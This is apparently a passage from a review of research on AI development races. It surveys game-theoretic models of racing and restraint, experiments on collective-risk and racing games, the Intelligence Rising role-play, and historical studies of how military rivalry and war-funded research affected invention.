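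Corin Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the beliefs of those who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks. Those advocates assume that it would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also make racing extremely dangerous:

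- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it, if that state lost control of it.
- Whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens, which could end liberal democracy.

In one model, states face a trust dilemma and could cooperate even if verification were far from perfect. In its illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it alone defects, 1 if both defect, and 0 if it alone cooperates. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do so.

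That figure is low because, in the worked example, being left behind is only slightly worse than a joint race. Katzke and Futerman say elsewhere that a state treats being at an adversary's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes. If the loser gets −100, the same as in a disaster, instead of 0, then with risks of 0.3 and 0.4 the confidence A needs rises from two-thirds to about 86%. This change makes a joint race worse, but it also makes restraint harder. Katzke and Futerman also imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and they accept that this government would build. It would therefore race despite being 80% confident of its rival's restraint, which does not fit well with the claim that verification could be far from perfect. They answer that war and the collapse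 of democracy add to the danger of racing, so their case depends on how large those added dangers are.

Their argument also applies only to a sudden, decisive advantage. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This effect matters even in a true prisoner's dilemma. With risks of 0.1 and 0.15, A gains 30 by racing only if B keeps holding back. If A's racing leads B to race too, A ends up with 27.5 and would have done better to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

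### Races in which everyone takes part

Many formal models assume that rivals race and are used to study how carefully they do so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

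The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than watching another team win, so the gain is *se*ε/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. When gain and cost balance,

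*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because skill then matters more to winning than taking risks does.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up and equals Δ/*e*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. At *s* = Δ/*e* that equals (1 − *e*)*s*, exactly what the runner-up gets by losing, so it does not bother. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

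| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because a team that does not know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on enmity and on μ. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal, because more teams then make a weak, reckless one less likely to win.

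In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, each equal to capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* measures how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 gives a 73% chance of winning if *m* is 2 and more than 99% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

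More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is more likely to win the race. When information is public, states that find they are far apart compete less, but states that find they are close cut safety sharply. In one set of simulations, with enmity at 0.9, public information was safer than private information when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher. Sharing information could therefore be wise early in a technology's development and harmful near the end, if races become more decisive as the science becomes clearer.

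Neither model can show that a race is unavoidable, because players in both have no option to stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that with entry costs, the best choice may be not to take part.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a technology race in which two states can choose to wait. The states move at random through three levels of knowledge about the technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or do nothing. Deployment is perfectly safe at the third level. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, but if there is a disaster, each state gets −1. Because *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

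In some of these equilibria, rivals delay out of self-interest. When enmity is low enough, neither deploys the technology until it is safe. When enmity is moderate, a state that has fallen behind waits until it catches up. The danger comes from a hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning if it gambles on deploying before the technology is safe. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. The risk of disaster then falls if the laggard catches up.

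In this model, making a technology safer can also make a race more dangerous. In an example with enmity at 0.3, the leader is one level of knowledge ahead of its rival. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk below about 17% each time, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can be expected to wait, and above 20% the leader waits too. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% therefore leads both states to deploy when they would otherwise have waited. These results describe the safest equilibrium available, and the rivals might fail to reach it. The states also delay only deployment. Knowledge keeps advancing whatever they do, so the model does not test whether they could stop research.

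### Whether holding back lowers the risk

Recent models differ on how much the risk of a shared catastrophe should deter racers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which a catastrophe would harm every player equally. The harm therefore cancels out of the condition that determines when players deploy, and rivals deploy earlier than a planner acting for everyone would, however severe the catastrophe.

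The worked example shows where this result comes from. Let a disaster cost each side *D* instead of 100. Against a racer, A gets 50(1 − *q*) − *qD* by racing and −*pD* by holding back, so the advantage of racing is

50(1 − *q*) − (*q* − *p*)*D*.

If a second racer adds nothing to the risk, *q* equals *p* and *D* does not affect A's choice. A then does better by racing even if disaster would mean extinction, as long as disaster is not certain. But if a second racer makes disaster even slightly more likely, a large enough *D* outweighs the prize. If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.35, A does better by not racing once *D* exceeds 650, which is 6.5 times the value of winning.

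The disagreement is therefore partly about facts. One side's restraint may make the other hurry less or give it time for safety work, in which case *q* is well above *p*. If the rival would build the same machine in the same way regardless, *q* and *p* are nearly equal. If the rival holds back, *D* matters in either case, because A would be creating a new risk. The cancellation is a reason not to drop out of a race alone, but it is a much weaker argument against an agreement that nobody race.

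*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma more directly. It defines each side's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A side that pauses alone always loses security under this definition, because the formula has no term for a disaster. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and losing control of AI is a more distant one. Governments may well think this way, but this is an assumption about their priorities, and the dilemma follows directly from it.

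Other researchers use evolutionary models, in which players copy strategies that have succeeded instead of calculating the best one. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers use extra resources and move more slowly than careless ones, who bear the risk themselves. This differs from a shared catastrophe because a developer can avoid the risk by being careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds players who respond to what their opponents do, and finds that competition can favour recklessness that depends on opponents' behaviour. The model accompanies an experiment on how people play such a game.

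### What the modellers take as given

The modeller chooses the payoffs, and a modest change in them can alter the answer. In the worked example, each side gets 50 when both hold back, so the two sides together lose nothing by giving up the technology. If the technology would cure diseases or make everyone richer, mutual restraint might be worth only 30 to each. A side then gains by racing alone if *p* is below 0.35, and if *q* is below about 0.13, both sides are better off racing than holding back together.

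The players in most of these models also know the risk. Nobody knows the risk for AI, and rivals may disagree about it. Suppose A believes that *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.15, while B believes they are 0.4 and 0.5. A sees a prisoner's dilemma and races. B thinks the race is a very bad idea, but expects a payoff of −40 if it holds back while A races and −25 if it races too, so it races. A single optimist can therefore start a race that everyone else would have avoided. Misjudging a rival's intentions can have much the same result.

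Treating a state or a company as one person also hides how differently a race can affect people. Grace notes that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but a great deal to investors and researchers who want fame or fortune. If most of the harm from a disaster fell on outsiders and the racing company lost only 20, racing alone would yield 100 − 120*p* and would be worthwhile until *p* reached about 0.42. The company would then face a prisoner's dilemma at risks where society as a whole faced an assurance game. A government can encourage restraint by making its companies bear more of the loss.

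### Repetition, verification and side payments

The simplest games have a single round, and neither player can check what the other is doing before choosing. Suppose instead that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with risks of 0.1 and 0.15 repeatedly, and that each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. If A races first, it gets 80 instead of 50 in that round, a gain of 30, but it gets 27.5 instead of 50 in each later round, a loss of 22.5. If another round follows with probability *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), and the threat of B racing in response deters A from racing first if *d* is above about 0.57.

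Repetition works only if there is a next round. A disaster could end the game, and so could a victory that leaves the loser unable to respond. Repetition is therefore more promising for technologies that bring a series of limited advantages than for one that lets the winner dominate at once.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a continuous version with two firms. Each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and by 5% if both kept level with safety research. Both would then prefer to keep level if racing brought an effective disaster risk above 5% a year. They might still race, because either firm might gain by pulling ahead of the other.

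Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing, meaning deliberate slowing, is not. At moderate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. The firms in this model care about their own profits and no government constrains them, so the result contradicts the idea that competition must always drive firms forward. It is weaker as a forecast because the model assumes that firms know how the risk changes and can see each other's progress. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

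Detection can also sustain cooperation when the game is not repeated. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose there is a probability *f* that B notices A's racing in time to join in. A then expects 27.5*f* + 80(1 − *f*) from cheating, which is less than 50 if *f* is above about 0.57. An inspector who catches somewhat more than half of all violations early enough would therefore turn the dilemma into an assurance game. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar choice for states that have agreed not to race for AI. The first to cheat has perhaps a 50% chance of winning the race that follows if cheating is detected quickly, and its chance may be much higher if detection is slow. Suppose that winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, and that losing is worth nothing. With a 50% chance of winning, cheating is worse than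 keeping the agreement if the race carries any risk of catastrophe. If the chance of winning is 90%, cheating is better unless that risk is above about 44%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, show that whether a race ends safely can depend on how quickly each firm detects that the other has stopped. In their model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and further development raises the risk of ruining both. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they halt no later than the point where the proportional gain in profit from going further equals the risk of disaster. Competition still takes them further than either would go alone. In one example, a firm whose rival had never started would stop after about 1.9 units of development, while two competing firms could go on to about 3.5. If detection is too slow, there is an equilibrium in which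 neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm also suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop, low trust leads to ruin in every equilibrium. With more trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

These models mostly leave out the security risk of inspection. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to monitor than most weapons because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that this would change if developers could spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power.

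Side payments help prevent a race when one side is more tempted to race than the other. Suppose A is content to hold back, but B would gain 30 by racing alone and A would lose 60. A can offer B something worth between 30 and 60 for as long as B holds back, and both are better off. If both are equally tempted, the payments cancel out. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a bargain of this kind, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. They find that when the rewards of leadership are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. This is probably because a leader with a narrow lead cannot safely share its knowledge, while a leader far ahead has little to fear from the laggard and so little reason to share.

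## Experiments and role-playing exercises

Game models predict what people will do if they understand the payoffs and care only about them. Researchers test whether people behave that way by paying volunteers to play small versions of these games.

### How rivalry affects research effort

When an industry with fierce competition does more research, the competition may be the cause, or a promising line of research may have attracted the competitors. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, avoided this ambiguity by setting the level of competition themselves. They paired students in Zurich as imaginary firms. In each period, one firm in a pair could buy a chance to move its technology up a step. A firm with better technology than its rival earned 200 points and the rival earned nothing. Two firms at the same level earned 100 points each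 under "no competition" and nothing under "full competition".

In the first experiment, 86 students playing firms decided how much to invest if they started level with their rival and if they started a step behind. Under full competition, level firms invested more because they would earn nothing until one of them pulled ahead. Their chance of success rose by about 10 percentage points in games likely to last a long time and by 6 points in short ones. Firms that started behind invested less because catching up would only bring them level, where neither firm would earn anything. Their chance of success fell by about 6 points in long games and 11 in short ones.

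In the second experiment, 118 students played for 50 periods. The leading firm in each pair reached an average technology level of 13.5 under full competition and 11.7 under no competition, so competition increased progress by about 15%. This supports the claim that rivalry speeds up research, but it does not show whether research depends on rivalry, because even under "no competition" a firm could double its income by pulling ahead. The inventions were also harmless, so the only reason to hold back was to save money.

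### Racing at one's own risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, adds danger to the race. They analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

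From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. With a 90% maximum, a winner who chose unsafe development at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

The payoffs help to explain this. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose safe development get 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10%, 27 if it is 60%, and 7 if it is 90%, so at the two higher settings both do worse than if they had played safe. But a single unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. Even at the 90% setting, that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player who tries it can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

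Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate task would be related to how they raced. Neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns and found that players had roughly twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind took more risks mainly when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, and even that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

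The players could not talk to each other, and a setback hurt only the winner. The experiment is therefore most relevant to companies that risk their own money, and provides little evidence about whether rivals could agree to avoid a shared disaster.

### A loss that everyone shares

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed the best-known experiment on a shared danger in 2008, with climate change in mind. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six players each received €40 and had ten rounds to collect €120 as a group. Each player could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reached the target, everyone kept the money they had not given. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. Giving money represents restraint, since each player gives up something to protect the group but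 would prefer the others to do it.

A fair share was €20, which left each member of a successful group with €20. If nobody gave anything, each could expect to keep €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50%, and €36 when it was 10%. Preventing the loss was therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%. At that risk, five of the ten groups reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. People responded to the danger, but half the groups failed even when success would have left members with five times what they could expect if nobody gave.

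Milinski's players could not communicate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later experiment of this type, in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players became less likely to give up when their group fell behind.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players propose a nonbinding target for the group and make a nonbinding pledge to contribute before making their real decisions. The players were 400 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each group member. Unless the group bought at least 150 chips, each member lost €15.

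If all ten students buy 15 chips, each spends €6. A student who backs out saves the €6 but triggers the €15 loss, so each student does better by keeping the bargain as long as the others do. This makes it an assurance game. Eight of ten groups reached 150 chips, and in each of the other two, a single student bought far fewer chips than promised. In a second treatment, students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten groups succeeded. Across both treatments, 18 of 20 groups of strangers cooperated, although nobody could enforce a promise.

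### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In the other two treatments, the students knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips. A computerised wheel picked the number after they had made their choices. All 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and none of the other four had more than a 20% chance. These students had pledged about 16 chips each, slightly more than the students who knew the threshold, but they bought only about 8.

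This happens because an extra chip can be worth less to its buyer than it costs. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the €15 loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays €0.05, so the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The group as a whole gains €2 from the same chip. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if the group bought 200 chips, but each student does better by leaving the expensive ones to others.

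Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range of possible thresholds and reported on 500 students. Their results for the known threshold and the widest range match the earlier results so closely that both sets probably come from the same games.

| Threshold, in chips | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
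|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to escape had at least a 30% chance of escaping. Widening the range by five chips on each side ended cooperation. The theory predicts a change at about this point, because an extra chip is no longer worth its price once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

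AI developers are in a similar position, since nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous. If they all knew that disaster began at a certain level, none would gain by going past it. But when they know only that the level lies somewhere ahead, each small advance adds a little risk for everyone, while its developer gets the whole reward. Finding out where the danger begins may therefore help coordination more than estimating how bad it would be.

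However, this result depends on the size of the loss. Students have a reason to cooperate only if the threshold's range is no wider than the loss divided by €0.95. If the loss had been €100 instead of €15, that limit would have been about 105 chips, and cooperation would have been in each student's interest even with a threshold between 100 and 200. A disaster that is very large compared with what rivals give up by holding back could therefore keep them in an assurance game despite considerable uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg never set the loss above €20, so their experiments do not test this.

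Acting in stages may also help. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play in groups of five over ten rounds. Each player began with 40 tokens and lost 90% of what was left if the group contributed less than a threshold amount. Groups gave about as much when the threshold was somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens as when they knew it was 100. Uncertainty did reduce contributions when the threshold was higher, averaging 150 tokens. The first result is only partly encouraging, because contributing 100 tokens guarantees safety if the threshold is known to be 100, but gives only an even chance if it lies anywhere from 50 to 150.

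An earlier experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe tested whether giving a group better information halfway through could help it avoid the loss. A warning that narrowed the range by 70% had no effect, but one that narrowed it by 90% more than doubled the probability of success compared with no warning. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities might help rivals coordinate in the same way, but they would probably have to be very precise.

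### Role-playing a race for AI

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they choose policies and direct research, in secret if they like, towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

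Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with a large research programme chose to cheat. In almost every game, the facilitator also explicitly offered a team about to deploy its system the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew a great deal about the dangers. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it.

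Players did sometimes hold back at an earlier stage, and pausing development before the most advanced systems existed often prevented a catastrophe, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several simulated years, and then agreed on strict verification. It also helped if each side guaranteed the other's autonomy, so that losing the race did not threaten a government's survival. Negotiations that began when a system was nearly ready usually failed.

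This evidence consists mostly of recollections. Three facilitators, who had all helped create the game, compared their memories and notes. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they do not say how many games included a pause or an agreement. They also decided what the players' actions achieved. The designers built part of the outcome into the rules by having companies race ahead unless governments acted early. Even so, Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that there is "no predetermined path" for AI.

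The game also has a last turn, after which nobody can retaliate against a team that breaks an agreement. Cheating is therefore more attractive in the game than it would be in reality if the first country to build very powerful AI gained only a temporary lead.

### From players to governments

The difference between presidents or chief executives and the students who play these games for a few euros may matter less than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups usually responded to the treatments in much the same way.

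The difference in circumstances is more serious. Governments and companies are groups, and a 2003 review by the psychologist Tim Wildschut and colleagues found that groups generally competed more than individuals in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Leaders also answer to other people. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (2015), Milinski divided groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three. The full study, which Milinski and colleagues published the following year, found that countries that elected a representative tended to choose selfish players, who gave little and relied on others to make up the difference. The fairer players very nearly made it up. Selfish leadership therefore made the burden less equal without necessarily preventing cooperation.

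Governments can also negotiate for years, inspect each other's facilities, and punish companies that break a ban. The students in Magdeburg could only post a proposal and a pledge, so governments may do better under uncertainty than the students did.

The threshold games' successes may be misleading too, because the games leave out the fear most important to the competition thesis, that the winner will dominate the losers. A student who buys no chips ends up with more money than the others but cannot use it to conquer them. In Intelligence Rising, where a winner could dominate the losers, agreements were rare and players often broke them. The two kinds of game differ in too many other ways to tell how much of this was due to that fear. A better test would give players a known danger threshold and let the winner of the race take everything from the loser.

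## Statistical studies of rivalry and invention

Historical records, unlike laboratory games, cover real armies, industries and inventors over decades or centuries. But when rivalry changes, other conditions change too. A war that frightens governments into funding research also closes trade routes and draws scientists into military service. Economists and political scientists try to isolate the effect of rivalry by comparing countries, industries or regions that the same event affected to different degrees.

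### Rivalry between states

Milner and Solstad tested whether countries adopt technology faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008, and measured how fast the amount of each technology per person grew. They measured concentration by each state's share of the world's population, city population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. They reason that when a few states are far ahead, the others have less to gain by trying to catch up, and fewer disputes arise in which being behind could hurt them.

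When concentration was one standard deviation below average, the amount of technology per person grew by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, doubling in 12 years instead of 16. The same estimate implies growth of about 2.9% a year, and doubling in 24 years, when concentration is one standard deviation above average. So rivalry made a large difference to speed, but technology also spreads with less of it. The estimate covers only adoption. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and how fast people invented the twenty technologies, so their result supports the claim that rivals copy each other but not Haldane's claim about research.

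In their account, adopting new technology takes a push because it usually harms somebody with influence. By 1853 members of the Swedish parliament had been debating and rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years. Some opponents warned that trains might spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. The Crimean War broke out that October. Sweden was not under attack, but the politician Johan August Gripenstedt compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to fund the railways. By the early 1870s railways took almost 15% of government revenue. The case fits the theory well, but it also shows that a state survived for decades without an important military technology.

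The main objection is that there is only one international system to study. Milner and Solstad have more than 80,000 observations, but concentration has a single value each year, so there are only 188 values, and those for neighbouring years are similar. The result therefore depends on a few long swings in concentration, and anything else that rose and fell with them could explain it. Technology also makes states powerful, so adoption could have changed concentration instead. Milner and Solstad answer that changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse, and that the result holds if they drop steel and energy from the measure of power. The relationship was also about 20% stronger without televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an enemy. These checks make reverse causation less likely, but they cannot rule out a third factor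 that changed first and influenced both.

Milner and Solstad add that powerful states may find it easier to jointly hold back a technology when there are few of them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. Two superpowers, even hostile ones, may therefore be more able to agree on restraint than ten middling powers.

### War without invention

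Constant war does not always produce better weapons. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman (2012) asks why western Europeans improved guns, fortifications and armed ships faster than Japan, India, the Ottoman Empire or China, where gunpowder originated. Historians have often credited Europe's military rivalries, but Hoffman objects that eighteenth-century India also had constant wars and an active market in weapons and soldiers, yet took most of its new weapons and tactics from Europe.

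His alternative is a model in which two rulers compete for a prize *P*, which might be glory, land or trade. A ruler who wants to fight pays a fixed cost *b* to set up an army and a tax system, then decides how much to spend. Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. Raising one unit of resources costs the rulers *c*₁ and *c*₂ in political trouble, such as tax revolts, where *c*₂ is at least as large as *c*₁. Both go to war only if

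*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)²,

and together they then spend *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Hoffman assumes that armies learn by fighting, so each unit spent brings another chance of an improvement, which later rulers on both sides can copy. Some illustrative numbers show how rivals can fight all the time and learn little:

| Situation | Prize | Fixed cost | Political cost per unit, for each ruler | Smallest prize worth a war | Total spending |
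|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours who tax easily | 100 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| Neighbours who tax with difficulty | 100 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 12.5 |
| Enemies separated by sea | 100 | 30 | 1 | 120 | 0 |

Indian rulers had difficulty raising taxes because local elites kept control of much of the revenue, and family quarrels over succession made victory worth less. Japanese soldiers had worked out how to fire muskets in continuous volleys some twenty years before Europeans did, but by the early seventeenth century the Tokugawa shoguns had defeated every domestic rival, and any remaining enemies were across the sea. The wars stopped, and so did that kind of innovation. China fought mostly against nomads, against whom mounted archers long worked better than guns. It was at war 56% of the time between 1500 and 1799, but only 3% of the time if wars against nomads are excluded.

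Hoffman's figures show that European military technology improved unusually fast. The English navy's firepower for a given amount of ship and crew grew by 0.4% a year between 1588 and 1680. Between 1600 and 1750, a French infantryman's effective firing rate rose at least sixfold, or by about 1.5% a year. By comparison, productivity in most large sectors of a preindustrial economy grew by 0.1% a year or less. Societies that fell behind also lost territory, and by 1800 Europeans had conquered about 35% of the globe, as the selection argument would lead us to expect.

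The weak point in Hoffman's explanation is the political cost of raising money, which nobody can observe and which he infers largely from taxes. In 1776 the central government collected about 7 grams of silver per person in China, 61 in France and 180 in England. But as he acknowledges, low taxes could also mean that the prize was small or the enemy different. He also knew the outcome when he built the model, and with only half a dozen regions to explain, other models might fit equally well. The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, a review of his later book, calls his case powerful but finds him less persuasive on how Europe came to have these characteristics. Even if his explanation is wrong, India remains a counterexample to the idea that rivalry is enough to produce invention.

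### Research paid for by war

Modern governments can pay for research directly rather than wait for armies to learn by fighting. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat 2023) examines the largest sudden increase in research funding in American history. Between 1940 and 1945, the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

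Gross and Sampat grouped American patents by county and field, and compared places where OSRD had paid for a large share of the work with places where it had paid for none. Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in both. By 1970 the counties and fields with the most OSRD work were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with none. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where researchers had developed radar, electronics patenting in 1960 was ten times its prewar level.

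Some of this growth may have displaced growth in other counties, since firms moved to the new centres. Gross and Sampat therefore also compared the United States with Britain and France. In the fields that OSRD had funded most heavily, patenting rose over 50% more in the United States after the war than in the other two countries. France had been occupied and Britain had spent heavily on the war, which may explain part of the gap, although the comparison accounts for anything that held back all fields equally.

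The study measures the effect of research funding, and rivalry matters only because it prompted that funding. Before the war, many American academics were wary of government money, and Washington paid for little research outside agriculture. The war overcame those doubts. It also permanently shifted American patenting towards electronics and communications. This is hard to reconcile with the view that technology follows a fixed path, since an emergency agency's choice of contracts was still affecting the direction of American invention 25 years later.

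Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked for a similar effect in industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and in French firms. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may fund industries that are about to grow anyway. Moretti and colleagues therefore used the part of each industry's funding that they could predict from changes in national defence research budgets, which tend to follow wars and political events rather than the prospects of particular industries. A 10% increase in government-funded research led firms to raise their own research spending by 5% to 6%, and productivity also rose. Firms in the same industry abroad did more research too.

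Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, reach a less favourable conclusion about military research. They reviewed the major changes in American research budgets since the Second World War and used those that were largely unexpected and not obviously connected to the state of the economy. When civil research funding raised the government's stock of research by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, mostly after eight to fifteen years. They found little evidence that defence research produced a lasting gain within fifteen years. Private research spending rose after an increase in defence funding but later fell back.

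Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy keeps military results from spreading, and that defence money goes mainly into developing products, while civil money pays for more basic research. They also warn that gains from defence research may take longer to appear. The two studies need not contradict each other, since Moretti and colleagues measured effects on industries and firms, and Fieldhouse and Mertens on the whole American economy. But if Fieldhouse and Mertens are right, a country could give up much of its military research without greatly slowing civil technology.

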